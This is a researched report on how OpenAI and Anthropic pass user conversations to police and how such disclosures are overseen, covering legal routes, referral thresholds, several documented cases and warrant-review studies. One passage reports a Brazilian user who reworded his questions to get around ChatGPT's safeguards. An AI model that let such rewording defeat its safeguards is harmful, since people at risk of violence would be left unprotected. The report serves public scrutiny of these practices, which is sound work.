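# External oversight of AI companies' decisions to disclose user data

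## How user conversations reach the authorities

When people use an AI chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, the company stores their messages on computers it controls, at least for a while. Software scans the conversations for signs of misuse, and staff read some of those it flags. The company sometimes passes what it has read to the police, and the police also demand data from the company. External oversight means that someone outside the company, such as a judge, inspector, regulator or auditor, examines whether it was right to disclose or withhold the data. The amount of oversight depends largely on how the data leaves the company.

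### Four routes

In a compelled disclosure, an agency serves the company with a subpoena, court order or warrant, and the company must produce what the document covers. In the United States, the kind of document needed depends on the kind of data. Anthropic's reports on government requests separate content (a user's prompts and Claude's responses) from non-content data such as the account holder's name and email address. An agency can obtain content with a search warrant, which a judge has to approve, and non-content data with a subpoena, which often needs no judge's approval. OpenAI (2026) makes the same distinction in its policy for government agencies, and also requires a request to name the responsible officer, identify the account, and state which records the agency wants and from what period. OpenAI then supplies only the data that the document specifies. It tells the user beforehand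 unless the law forbids it or there is an exceptional reason not to, such as danger to somebody.

An emergency request also starts with the authorities, but without legal process. An officer tells the company that someone's life or safety is in danger and asks for data at once. OpenAI expects the officer to describe the emergency, explain why there is too little time to get a legal order, and show how the data would avert the harm. Anthropic makes an exception for an emergency that may result in "imminent physical harm or death". A company employee weighs the officer's reasons.

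In a referral, the company finds something in a user's conversations, decides that the authorities ought to know, and tells them without being asked. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to a company post cited in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026).

The fourth route is for child sexual abuse material. US federal law (18 USC 2258A) requires online service providers that learn of such material to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a nonprofit whose CyberTipline passes reports on to the police. Under Anthropic's own rules, as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, the company undertakes to report AI-generated material as well as photographs of real children, along with attempts to entice a minor into sexual activity. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) attributes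 most of the company's reports to hash matching, in which software compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known images. The statute does not require companies to search for this material, so they choose how hard to look, but they have little discretion once they find it.

In referrals for threatened violence, by contrast, the company decides everything, including what to look for, who reads the conversations, what counts as dangerous enough to report, and whom to call.

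### From flag to phone call

OpenAI described the process most fully in *Our commitment to community safety*, a post from April 2026. The process begins with automated tools that analyze what users write and how they behave. These include classifiers (programs trained to sort text into categories), reasoning models, hash matching and blocklists. OpenAI says it has also made ChatGPT better at recognizing warning signs that emerge only over a long conversation or across several.

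This first stage has a separate threshold from the one for calling the police, and it determines which conversations a person sees. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister in February and promised that the company would periodically reassess the thresholds in its automated systems for detecting violence (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI has not published those thresholds.

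A flagged conversation goes next to what OpenAI calls trained personnel, who look at the exchange, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time. They can treat it as a violation, send it up for closer review, or dismiss it as low risk. In the limited subset of cases that get closer review, staff assess the level of risk using "structured criteria", and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. If the conversations show a sufficient risk to other people, OpenAI notifies law enforcement.

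OpenAI does not say who makes the final decision or how senior that person is, and it gives no deadline for any stage. It has not published its structured criteria. It also does not say whether it records the reasons when a human reviewer reads a flagged conversation and decides not to refer it, how long it keeps any such record, or whether anyone looks at the case again. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, refers to "clear review processes", but without these details the processes are probably unclear to outsiders.

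The decision to ban an account is separate from the decision to tell the authorities, and a ban is usually the only action taken. According to OpenAI, most enforcement happens directly between the company and the user. When it finds a bannable offence, it aims to cut off access at once, close the user's other accounts and block new ones. Blocking new accounts is hard. O'Leary told the minister that the person responsible for the attack at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, had used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the person's name became public. OpenAI had closed the first account in June 2025. A ban that works also stops the company from seeing what the user writes, a drawback the companies do not discuss.

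Users can appeal against a ban. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about one in ten of those contested. The bans cover every kind of violation, so the reversal rate is weak evidence of how often judgments about violence are mistaken. Neither company describes any appeal against a referral, and it is hard to see how one would work after the event, because a police visit cannot be undone as a ban can.

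The message to the police is the least documented step. OpenAI does not state whether it sends the whole conversation or extracts, whether it includes ChatGPT's replies, which agency it contacts, or whether it ever tells the user. The contents can matter a great deal to the user. In a Brazilian case Rijo describes, OpenAI gave information about a farmer to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer's lawyer argues that investigators received his queries but none of ChatGPT's answers.

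Anthropic has published less than OpenAI about the full process, and much of what outsiders know comes from police documents. *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) draws on the arrest report for a woman in Florida who allegedly told Claude in September that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office. According to the investigators, Anthropic's platform monitors for key phrases and potentially threatening content, and her statements were severe enough to be sent to a human review team, which reported them. The steps are the same as OpenAI's, but this account comes from a sheriff's office and is presumably simplified.

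Police records also give some idea of the timing. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a user who claimed on a Friday afternoon in August to have bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. The company notified the San Francisco police at nine o'clock the following Tuesday. A spokesperson called this the safeguards process "working as intended". Outsiders cannot tell whether the software was slow to flag the messages, reviewers were slow to read them, or someone spent the weekend deciding, or whether there was any fault at all. Brinsa, a consultant, does not think Anthropic should have stayed quiet, but complains that its policies set out what the company may do without specifying who does it, how fast, against what threshold, or what happens to conversations that fall below it.

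### The line for calling the police

A referral threshold is the test a company uses to decide whether to send a flagged conversation to the authorities. OpenAI has worded its threshold several ways within about a year, and the wordings differ more than they appear to.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* said in August 2025 that the company might refer a case if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary's letter gives another version of the test from the same period. She wrote that staff who reviewed the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025 "did not identify credible and imminent planning", and so did not refer it. Requiring evidence of planning is a demanding test, since a user who writes for weeks about hating former colleagues and admiring past attackers, but never mentions a weapon or a date, has arguably not planned anything.

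OpenAI's current test is "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The company describes the criteria as flexible, because a user may pose a danger without ever discussing "the target, means, and timing" of an attack. Reviewers previously had to find a plan, but now they have to judge a risk, which may rest on mood, fixation and circumstance. According to O'Leary, OpenAI would refer the account that it only banned in 2025 under the new protocol. The company's wording has also become firmer, from "may refer" a qualifying case in 2025 to "we notify law enforcement" in April 2026.

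The public learned of the looser test in 2026, but OpenAI may have adopted it earlier. In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary said the work with outside experts on the criteria began "several months" earlier, which would put its start in 2025. No outsider could have noticed the change when it happened.

The new wording keeps "imminent" but no longer requires any stated timing. If the user has not indicated when, the reviewer must infer imminence from something else, and OpenAI has not published what. A looser test should produce fewer missed referrals, in which the company stays silent about a user who meets its threshold, and more wrongful ones, which bring the police to someone who posed no real threat. That trade may be worth making, but OpenAI has released no error rates from before or after the change, so the size of each effect cannot be checked.

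OpenAI also said in the August 2025 post that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy. It has since introduced alerts to other people in these cases. OpenAI may alert parents if a teenager whose account is linked to theirs is in acute distress, and adults can name someone for the company to alert, according to *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*.

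Anthropic has no comparable published test, but its privacy policy has a clause on disclosure, which it rewrote in the summer of 2026. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, compares the old and new texts. Since 8 July, Anthropic may share personal data with law enforcement where it has "a good-faith belief that disclosure is reasonably necessary" for any of several purposes, including to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property" and to address "fraud or other illegal activity". Tech Jack Solutions described this as ending a requirement for formal legal process, but conceded that it had yet to confirm the earlier text. The earlier text contradicts that description, because it already allowed Anthropic to disclose data to third parties if it determined that this was necessary to protect anyone's health and safety. The new clause does, however, name law enforcement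 as a recipient, and it adds harm to property and illegal activity in general as grounds for disclosure.

A clause like this limits what Anthropic allows itself to do but doesn't specify when the company will act within those limits. A user who read it closely could not tell whether an angry joke would lead the company to contact the police. The rewritten policy covers only consumer accounts, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. Business customers have their own agreements.

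Anthropic also promises that it "does not disclose information about customers or end users" to governments without valid legal process, except in emergencies. This promise covers only responses to government requests, so it does not apply when Anthropic refers a user to the authorities on its own initiative.

### What the law permits

The main American statute is the Stored Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1986. Its section on voluntary disclosure, 18 USC 2702, generally forbids a company that offers communication or computing services to the public from divulging the contents of its customers' communications. The most relevant exception applies when the provider believes in good faith that someone could die or be seriously hurt and that the disclosure cannot wait. A parallel exception covers non-content records. Both apply to emergency requests from officers and to referrals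 that companies make without being asked.

The exception permits disclosure but does not require it. A provider that discloses on a good-faith reading of the statute has a defence if the user sues. The exception does not contain the word "imminent", so OpenAI and Anthropic are setting their own limit when they use it, and they could drop it without breaking this law. The Act provides one form of oversight by requiring the Attorney General to report to Congress each year on the emergency disclosures that the Department of Justice receives. Those reports do not cover disclosures to state and local police, such as the San Francisco department that Anthropic called in August.

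Anthropic's privacy clause is much broader than this exception. It also covers serious harm to property and "other illegal activity", which need not involve a danger of death or injury. If the Act applies, the company would need another exception to disclose the contents of conversations that involve no such danger, perhaps the user's consent through the terms of service or the protection of the company's own property.

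It is unclear whether the Act applies to chatbots. It was written for services that let people send messages to one another and services that store or process customers' data remotely, and a chatbot fits neither category well. The user writes to the company's own software, so the company looks more like the recipient of the message than its carrier, and the Act lets a recipient consent to disclosure. The ban on disclosing content held for remote processing may not apply either, even though ChatGPT and Claude process what customers send. That ban applies only if the provider has no authority to look at the content for other purposes, and AI companies reserve such authority. Anthropic, for instance, may use consumers' conversations to train its models unless they opt out, and may use flagged conversations even if they do.

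The Stored Communications Act may cover chatbots, because its definition of remote computing is broad and users plausibly expect a private chatbot conversation to have the same protection as their email. OpenAI behaves as though the Act governs it, requiring a warrant for content and preserving data on request under the Act's procedure. If a court ruled that the Act does not cover chatbots, the federal ban on voluntarily disclosing conversations would no longer apply, and the remaining limits would be mostly the companies' policies and any state law. The duty to report child abuse material would also come into question, because that statute uses the Act's two categories of provider to define who must report.

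The Act may also explain why referrals about people abroad go through US authorities. It defines a "governmental entity" as an American one, so the emergency exception does not clearly cover sending content directly to a foreign police force. The referral in the Brazilian case went to the FBI first, as did one in November about a man in Namyangju, South Korea. Annoyed by one of Claude's answers, he had written that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters. Kim (2026) reported in *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?* that Anthropic immediately gave the message and the user's details to the FBI, which asked the Korean police for help. Officers reached his home eight days after he wrote the message, with a special unit standing by, and concluded that he posed no danger.

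Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), any handling of personal data, including a referral to the authorities, needs one of six legal grounds. A legal obligation justifies most compelled disclosures. Protecting someone's "vital interests" covers danger to life, though the regulation's preamble treats it as a fallback for when no other ground plainly fits. The most likely ground for a referral is the company's "legitimate interests". The preamble counts alerting the authorities to a possible crime as one of these, but the company must still weigh it against the user's rights. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* listed legitimate interests as the ground for detecting misuse. Sending a European user's messages to the FBI would need a further justification because the data would leave the EU. OpenAI serves its European users through an Irish company, which asks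 the Irish authorities for a judge's authorisation except in emergencies.

In Europe, the Digital Services Act also requires a hosting service that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety to inform the police promptly. The United States has no general equivalent. Anthropic accepts that the Act covers certain features of Claude.ai, but it is less clear whether an ordinary chat counts as hosting.

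### The unasked disclosure

Surveillance oversight developed to deal with states seeking information from people who have not volunteered it. To get a warrant, a police officer must set out a suspicion in writing, and a judge can refuse the application. The application is kept on file, so a defence lawyer may later challenge it or an inspector may review it. Even an emergency request, which has the weakest safeguards of any request the state initiates, requires an officer to identify themselves and give a reason.

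A referral bypasses all this because the state has demanded nothing. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches, binds the government. It applies to a private company only when the company acts as the government's agent, and a company that reads its own servers on its own initiative ordinarily does not. So no judge has to approve the search or the decision to pass on what it found. A court may see the conversation later if prosecutors bring charges, as they did in Florida, but it will be deciding what the user did. In Namyangju the police closed the case at the scene, so there is no prosecution in which a court might read the messages. When the company decides against a referral, the only record is whatever note the reviewer left in the company's own system.

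Governments also influence companies' decisions to refer users to the police. O'Leary wrote her letter two days after a meeting with Canadian ministers, and at their request OpenAI agreed to set up direct points of contact for Canadian police. It also committed to working with the government on the referral criteria. The ministers would have needed a statute to require OpenAI to report worrying conversations, and would probably have had to defend it in court. Through the meeting they obtained some of the same cooperation, with no judge or inspector to examine the terms.

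## What goes wrong in disclosure decisions

The decision that did most to make referrals a public issue was a decision not to make one.

### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five children and a teacher before taking her own life. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier but decided not to tell the police. O’Leary explained to the Canadian government that the company's software had flagged the account, and that staff had then considered both whether she had broken the usage policies and whether to refer her to the police.

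That decision may not strictly count as a missed referral, because OpenAI maintains that the account did not meet the threshold the company used in June 2025. If so, the reviewers correctly applied a bad rule, and the remedy was to rewrite it, as OpenAI has since done. If not, the rule may have been adequate and the reviewers misread the conversations, in which case a new rule won't help much. Outsiders can't tell which happened without the conversations and the reviewers' notes, and OpenAI has published neither.

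Her second account exposed a different fault, in OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who come back. Even a good referral threshold doesn't help when the company fails to connect an account to someone it has already banned.

It is uncertain whether a referral would have prevented the killings. The police would have received a report about someone who, as far as OpenAI could see, had no definite plan, and their response would have had to remain effective for eight months. Psychologists since Baruch Fischhoff in the 1970s have found that people who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was, and everyone who reads the conversations now knows the outcome. A fair reviewer would therefore ask what a careful person should have concluded in June 2025.

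### Threats that users call jokes

Three of Anthropic's referrals are fairly well documented, and in all three the user has since denied meaning what they wrote, or at least played it down. The San Francisco man who claimed in August to have bought an AR-15 rifle told a local newspaper that he had been joking. According to the police report, as summarised in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Anthropic told officers that he intended to kill its employees. The company also banned his account. By 4 September the police had not arrested or charged him.

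The Florida woman fared much worse. She wrote at 5:10 on a Saturday morning in September that she would shoot up the sheriff's office, and the next night that she had a new gun. By Wednesday deputies had arrested her at home and a felony charge had been filed in court, Constantin reports. The charge is a second-degree felony, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, and can carry up to 15 years in prison in Florida. The sheriff said that she described using AI like a "diary", and her defence may rest on that description. The Florida statute applies to threats that a person sends in a form someone else may see. It is debatable whether a user has done so if she thinks only a machine will read her messages, even though the company's staff can read them.

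The Korean case became public only this week, so the reporting needs checking. Police in Namyangju confirmed the central facts to the news agency AFP, whose text appears in New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026). Officers went to the home of a man in his forties on 2 December to look for explosives, found nothing dangerous and closed the case. Euronews' *Police raid South Korean man's home over threats against Anthropic* (2026) gives the same outline. The evidence for Anthropic's handover to the FBI is thinner, because AFP attributes it to local reports that quote neither Anthropic nor the FBI. "Raid" may also be too strong, since by Kim's account the tactical unit only stood by.

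Accounts differ somewhat on what happened next. *惊动FBI！韩国男子对AI扬言“炸Anthropic总部”，韩警方上门排查* (Lin and Yang, 2026) cites the Korean broadcaster MBC as reporting that police are still considering whether they can punish someone for words typed to a chatbot and never posted in public. That is compatible with officers having ended the visit. The threat, the search and its result are reliably reported. Anthropic very likely played a role, but the company has not confirmed it.

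The law's emergency exception is for dangers that cannot wait, so the timing of these cases is odd. If Anthropic's staff believed that the San Francisco man had a rifle and a target, Tuesday was too late to call the police. If they did not believe this, it is unclear why they called. In the Korean case, Anthropic reportedly acted at once, and police forces presumably spent most of the eight days passing the message to one another. The man had also threatened to send explosives by freight, and a parcel sent the same evening might have reached California before officers reached him.

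In San Francisco and Namyangju, the threats were against Anthropic. Any business would call the police about a threat to its staff, and days after the August messages, security guards reportedly stopped a man in the company's lobby who said that an executive would be killed. Still, the people deciding whether the user was serious worked in the building he had threatened, so they had good reason to be cautious and little reason to give him the benefit of the doubt. An outside reviewer would probably want to look at referrals of this kind first.

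### What the police receive

The Brazilian case is harder to classify. For almost two months, a 36-year-old farmer in Espírito Santo wrote to ChatGPT about killing himself and his eight-year-old son and about attacking police officers. Teletica's *Peligrosa consulta hecha a Chatgpt provocó que la Policía lo detuviera* (2026), a BBC report in Spanish, reproduces some of the messages. In one, he said he had offered someone 50,000 to kill him and the boy, and that the person had refused because the target was a child. Investigators say he also researched ricin, a poison, and reworded his questions to get around ChatGPT's safeguards.

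The state police received OpenAI's report through the FBI and arrested him three days later, on 19 June, because they understood that he meant to kill the boy before the 20th. OpenAI has not said when it made the report, so it is unclear how much of the two months had passed before it acted.

Officers found four bottles of unidentified substances and a knotted rope. The head of the state's cybercrime police said that everything the platform had told them proved correct. The man was released after 54 days in custody because the investigation had run late, but he had to wear an electronic tag and stay away from his son and the boy's mother. In mid-September he still faced no charges. Brazilian law normally punishes a crime only once somebody has begun to carry it out, so the case depends largely on whether he really approached a killer. His lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot.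 Investigators hoped to find out from his phone whether he had contacted anyone.

Most reviewers would probably agree that OpenAI was right to report the Brazilian man who told ChatGPT he wanted to kill his son. Maíra Fernandes, a criminal lawyer interviewed by the BBC, thought the decision understandable because the supposed victim was a specific child whom the police could identify. The incomplete disclosure is more troubling. The defence lawyer complained that the police received none of ChatGPT's replies, and the police confirm this, according to InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), a Ukrainian version of the BBC report. Fernandes argued that investigators need the whole exchange because the replies would show whether the chatbot was reacting to him or steering him.

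OpenAI would not tell the BBC why it had left out ChatGPT's replies. It may have wanted to disclose as little as possible, which is usually good practice. But the replies are also a record of how its own product behaved, and in April Florida had opened a criminal investigation into whether ChatGPT played a part in a shooting at Florida State University. There is no evidence that this influenced the decision, but a company in that position should not be the only one choosing which half of a conversation the police see. Under this report's definition, a referral that discloses too little is wrongful, even if the company was right to contact the police.

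Another case is easier to judge because there was plenty of evidence outside the chat. In August, OpenAI reported a Florida man who had described shooting his ex-girlfriend outside her gym if she rejected him. He had bought three guns, sent her photographs of them and harassed her with calls and texts, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. The conversation mainly brought this evidence to the FBI's attention. He pleaded guilty to three charges and avoided prison.

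In April, RAID, a French police tactical unit, arrested a man in Strasbourg who had asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. Officers found no weapon, and prosecutors dropped the case because he had only put questions to an AI. He went from custody to involuntary treatment in hospital. Particle News' *FBI flag of ChatGPT threat leads to RAID arrest in Strasbourg* credits the FBI with detecting the exchange, so it is unclear whether OpenAI referred him to the authorities at all.

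### Why most referrals could be wrong

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when the thing it detects is rare. The inputs below are illustrative because no company has published its error rates and nobody knows how many users are planning violence.

Suppose a chatbot has 900 million users, of whom 900 are planning an attack. The company's software flags 90% of the planners and 0.1% of everyone else. Human reviewers then read the flagged conversations, confirm 90% of the planners and clear 99% of the others.

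| Stage | Real planners | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who uses the chatbot | 900 | about 900 million |
| Software flags | 810 | about 900,000 |
| Reviewers refer to the police | 729 | about 9,000 |

Of roughly 9,700 referrals, 729, or about 7.5%, correctly identify a planner. The police visit about twelve harmless people for each dangerous one. The process also misses 171 planners: the software fails to flag 90, and reviewers clear the other 81.

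More careful review is unlikely to improve the ratio much. For half the referrals to be right, reviewers would have to clear about 99.92% of the harmless conversations that reach them. Relaxing the threshold makes the ratio worse. If reviewers referred 95% of the planners but cleared only 98% of the others, they would catch about 40 more planners and refer 9,000 more harmless people.

The number of planners affects the accuracy of referrals at least as much as staff quality does. If there were 9,000 planners instead of 900, about 45% of referrals would be right at the original error rates.

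Two of the example's simplifications make the company look more accurate than it would be. First, the example gives each user one chance of a false flag, whereas real software screens many conversations per user. At 0.1% per conversation, a harmless user who had a hundred conversations would have nearly a 10% chance of at least one flag, so a usable detector has to be much more accurate than that. Second, the example assumes that reviewers are as good at clearing flagged jokes as any others. Reviewers mostly see the same text as the software, so when it mistakes a joke for a threat, a tired reviewer may well do the same.

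OpenAI made a little over 200 referrals in the third quarter, a rate of about 800 a year, which is far below the 9,700 in the example. Its process must be stricter than the example's, or the signs it looks for must be rarer, so the share of its referrals that are right could be much higher than 7.5%. But a strict process misses people. If there really were 900 planners in a year, OpenAI would miss at least 100 of them even if every referral were right.

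### When the police arrive

Twelve wrongful referrals for every correct one might be justified if a police visit meant only an awkward fifteen minutes for an innocent person. Presumably that is often the case, and the Namyangju visit seems to have ended more or less that way.

Police sometimes kill the person they were called to help. The Washington Post counted 178 such fatal shootings in the United States from 2019 to 2021. In Canada, a police officer in Edmundston, New Brunswick, shot and killed Chantel Moore during a wellbeing check in 2020. Nobody keeps a good count of welfare checks, so the death rate is unknown, though the risk on any one visit is surely small. It is probably higher when officers have just been told that the person owns a gun and wants to kill someone, as they would be after most referrals.

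Officers who act on a remote report cannot verify it on the way. The extreme example is "swatting", in which a hoaxer sends armed police to someone's address. In 2017 a caller in Los Angeles falsely reported a killing and a hostage-taking at a house in Wichita, Kansas, and an officer shot dead Andrew Finch, who had come to the door and knew nothing about the call. Unlike a hoaxer, a company that makes a referral believes what it reports, but the officers who respond are in much the same position, because they are acting on a frightening story from people who have never met the suspect.

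The less dramatic harms are easier to find in the known cases, which include 54 days in custody, a felony charge and compulsory treatment. Police contact that leads to no further action may also cause harm. Amanda Geller and colleagues surveyed young men in New York City for a 2014 study and found more symptoms of anxiety and trauma among those the police had stopped more often. However, street stops differ from home visits, and the survey could not establish whether the stops or the symptoms came first.

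The evidence that disclosures help people is no better. Since 2017, Facebook has run a comparable programme in which its staff alert local emergency services about users who may be at risk of suicide. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that it had helped responders reach about 3,500 people in a year. That figure doesn't measure how many of them were in danger or benefited from the visit. Ian Barnett and John Torous argued in a medical journal in 2019 that Facebook was in effect practising public health, and owed the public the openness that medical research requires.

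### Which mistakes become public

After a mass shooting, the police search the attacker's devices, journalists look for ignored warnings, and a company that had closed the attacker's account would find it hard to keep that secret. In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to Tumbler Ridge for the company's failure to report the shooter. British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). By then Canadian officials had summoned the company's safety team and threatened regulation, and the family of an injured girl had sued.

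A wrongful referral leaves far less evidence. The officers look around and leave, the user may not learn that a chatbot company sent them, and people the police have just questioned about a massacre rarely want publicity. The public heard about Anthropic's cases because a newspaper obtained a police report, a sheriff talked to a television station and the Namyangju police answered reporters' questions. OpenAI's more than 200 referrals in one quarter have produced only a handful of news stories.

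OpenAI also chooses which of its referrals to publicise. In October it claimed that its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo points out that it supported this with links to two news reports and gave no figures for arrests or charges. One of the reports was about the Brazilian farmer.

Successful disclosures are also hard to identify, because when one works, no attack happens. A man who does nothing after a police visit may have been harmless all along, or the visit may have stopped him. OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, concludes that the report about the man with three guns "plausibly prevented harm", and even in that case a stronger claim would be hard to support.

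A manager who is unsure about a conversation knows that not reporting it could lead to a death and a parliamentary inquiry, while calling the police will probably lead to officers visiting a stranger's home. The law also favours reporting, since it protects disclosures made in good faith. This very likely pushes companies to report more.

Governments fine banks for failing to report suspicious transactions but rarely for reporting too many. Előd Takáts argued in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) that heavy fines make banks report so much that investigators can no longer pick out the cases that matter. AI companies face lawsuits and public anger instead of fixed fines, and 200 referrals a quarter is not many, so the comparison is more a warning that pressure could push them toward over-reporting than a description of what happens now.

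Companies also face some pressure to disclose less. Wilkins's article carried the line "Watch what you tell Claude", and users who feel watched can switch to another chatbot. But users react this way whether or not a referral was justified, which gives a company a reason to make fewer referrals or keep them quiet, and hardly any reason to make them more accurate. The publicity also doesn't explain everything, since OpenAI had probably begun to loosen its criteria before the shooting, when nobody outside the company was blaming it.

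### Forged emergency requests

A company can misjudge the person asking for data as well as the user. Bloomberg reported in March 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses to hackers posing as police officers. The hackers had broken into the email systems of real police forces and used them to send fake emergency requests. Discord, a chat service, admitted that it had also fulfilled a forged request. Researchers suspected that some of the hackers were teenagers. Bloomberg reported the following month that criminals had used data from such requests to harass and sexually extort people, including children.

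Forged emergency requests work because a forger with a stolen police email account needs no legal papers and only has to invent a victim. Companies also usually comply. Apple supplied data in response to 93% of the emergency requests it received in the second half of 2020, and Meta did so for 77% in the first half of 2021. The incentives are much the same as with referrals. If a company refuses a genuine request and someone dies, the public will probably hear about it, but the victim of a forged request may never find out how a stranger got their address.

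In November 2024 the FBI warned American companies that criminals were increasingly using hacked American and foreign government email accounts to send fraudulent emergency requests for user data. It described sellers on criminal forums who offered the accounts along with guidance on how to write the requests.

The victims in these reports were customers of phone makers and social networks, but an AI company would also be an attractive target. The hackers in 2021 obtained mostly contact details, but the emergency exception also allows a company to hand over content, and a person's chatbot history could contain their illnesses, debts and affairs. OpenAI requires an explanation with an emergency request, but a forger could write a convincing one, so it does not show that the request comes from a police officer. The FBI advised companies to look for doctored signatures and logos, check that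 the legal codes matched the agency that cited them, and contact the agency if in doubt. Calling the police station on a number that the company has looked up itself would expose most of these forgeries and take a few minutes.

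## Approval before disclosure: judges, secret courts and commissioners

Calling a police station back can establish that an emergency request comes from a real officer, but not that the officer has a good reason for making it. Under prior approval, an independent person reviews the reasons and decides whether to allow the disclosure before anyone hands over the data. In theory this is the best protection available, because it can prevent a wrongful disclosure. The usual complaint is that approvers say yes so routinely that the review changes nothing.

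### One side of the story

In an ordinary American case, a police officer sends a judge an affidavit (a sworn statement of the facts). The judge decides whether it shows probable cause, which roughly means that a sensible person would expect to find evidence of a crime in the place the officer wants to search. Usually the judge has only the affidavit to go on. Lawyers call such a proceeding ex parte, because only one party takes part. Excluding the suspect makes sense, since a suspect who heard about the application could delete the evidence, but it leaves nobody to point out what the officer got wrong or left out.

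Refusing also takes the judge more effort than approving. In Utah, for example, software drafts most of the approved warrant, but a judge who refuses has to give a reason. The officer will probably rewrite the application and send it back, perhaps the same night. Like companies deciding on referrals, judges are more likely to be blamed for a wrong refusal than for a wrong approval, since a bad approval rarely comes to light. Even when a court later finds a warrant invalid, it can generally admit the evidence if the officers relied on the warrant in good faith.

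### Three minutes in Utah

Few researchers had measured how judges handle warrant applications before *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) analysed the records of Utah's electronic warrant system. Officers apply online, and the software logs when the judge opens each application and when the judge decides. The data cover 33,465 applications that more than 3,200 officers sent to about 120 judges between March 2017 and January 2020. A Utah officer who wanted a chatbot user's messages would probably apply this way, since the system has a template for data held by online services.

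Judges approved 93% of applications on first submission and 98% eventually, excluding those that officers withdrew. The median review, from opening the file to decision, took three minutes and three seconds. About one in ten took less than a minute.

Judges spent hardly any more time on longer applications. The correlation between an approved application's length and the time the judge spent on it was 0.069, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A statistical model that allowed for the type of warrant, the judge and the time of day found that judges spent about one extra minute for every 600 words, which is around two and a half times the average adult's reading speed. The researchers concluded that judges had skimmed or only partly read at least half of the applications they approved. Leaving out drink-driving forms, standard wording and resubmissions made little difference.

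They also read 231 randomly chosen approved applications, and then 40 of those that judges had approved within a minute. Most seemed to deserve approval, but several had very thin grounds. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a nearly 2,700-word request to enter a home at night without knocking. Another took 39 seconds to approve a warrant to seize "a rose gold iPhone" with a broken screen protector. The warrant did not say whose phone it was, so on its face it covered anybody's, though the mistake was probably harmless.

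Utah's judiciary disputes the findings. It told KSL NewsRadio that the data contained errors it had pointed out almost a year before publication, and that judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant (*Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions*, 2026). The two figures may conflict less than they seem to, because the three minutes that KSL NewsRadio described as an average is a median, and a few very long reviews can raise an average well above the median. The researchers' own average was about nine minutes after they removed 17 extreme cases. Their measure also includes interruptions, such as a phone call taken while a file is open, so it tends to overstate reading time. The more worrying possibility is that the software restarted the timing when it logged judges out, as some had reported. The researchers found no sign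 of this but admit that their version of the data probably would not have shown it.

Utah's judges refused some applications, and spent a median of nearly seven minutes on those. Some judges approved almost everything, while others in the same district approved less than 80%. Police officers told the researchers that they sometimes held an application back until a more favourable judge came on duty. If officers do this mostly with weaker applications, lenient judges receive the weakest ones and still approve nearly all of them, so the real difference between judges is probably larger than the difference in their approval rates.

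Judges also reviewed warrant applications quickly before electronic systems existed. In a 1985 study, Richard Van Duizend and colleagues watched 84 warrant proceedings and recorded a median length of two minutes and twelve seconds. Electronic systems may have changed how police behave more than how judges do. *Electronic Warrants Undermine Our Rights*, an article in Tech Policy Press, argues that having to go and see a judge used to discourage officers from applying unless they were fairly sure of their case. Applications in Utah rose from about 27 a day in 2017 to 37 a day in 2019, though the growth of digital evidence and new laws requiring warrants could also explain the increase. Nobody can check whether the quality of applications fell, because the state keeps the text of refused ones for only a few weeks or months.

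### The secret court's two sets of figures

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is the court that critics most often call a rubber stamp. Congress created it in 1978 to approve the surveillance of suspected spies and terrorists in the United States. It sits in secret, and its eleven judges, who also serve on ordinary federal courts, take week-long turns on duty. Between 1979 and 2012 the government made 33,900 requests and the judges refused eleven.

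Those totals leave out most of the court's work. Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, described the procedure in his *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley* and in an earlier letter enclosed with it. The government sends a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a ruling. One of the court's own lawyers checks it against the statute, often telephones the Justice Department with questions, and writes the judge an analysis of its weaknesses. The judge forms a provisional view, which the lawyer passes on to the government. The government can then add facts, narrow the request, ask for a hearing or drop the request. The totals count only the final applications, which the government files after this process, when it usually knows how the judge will rule.

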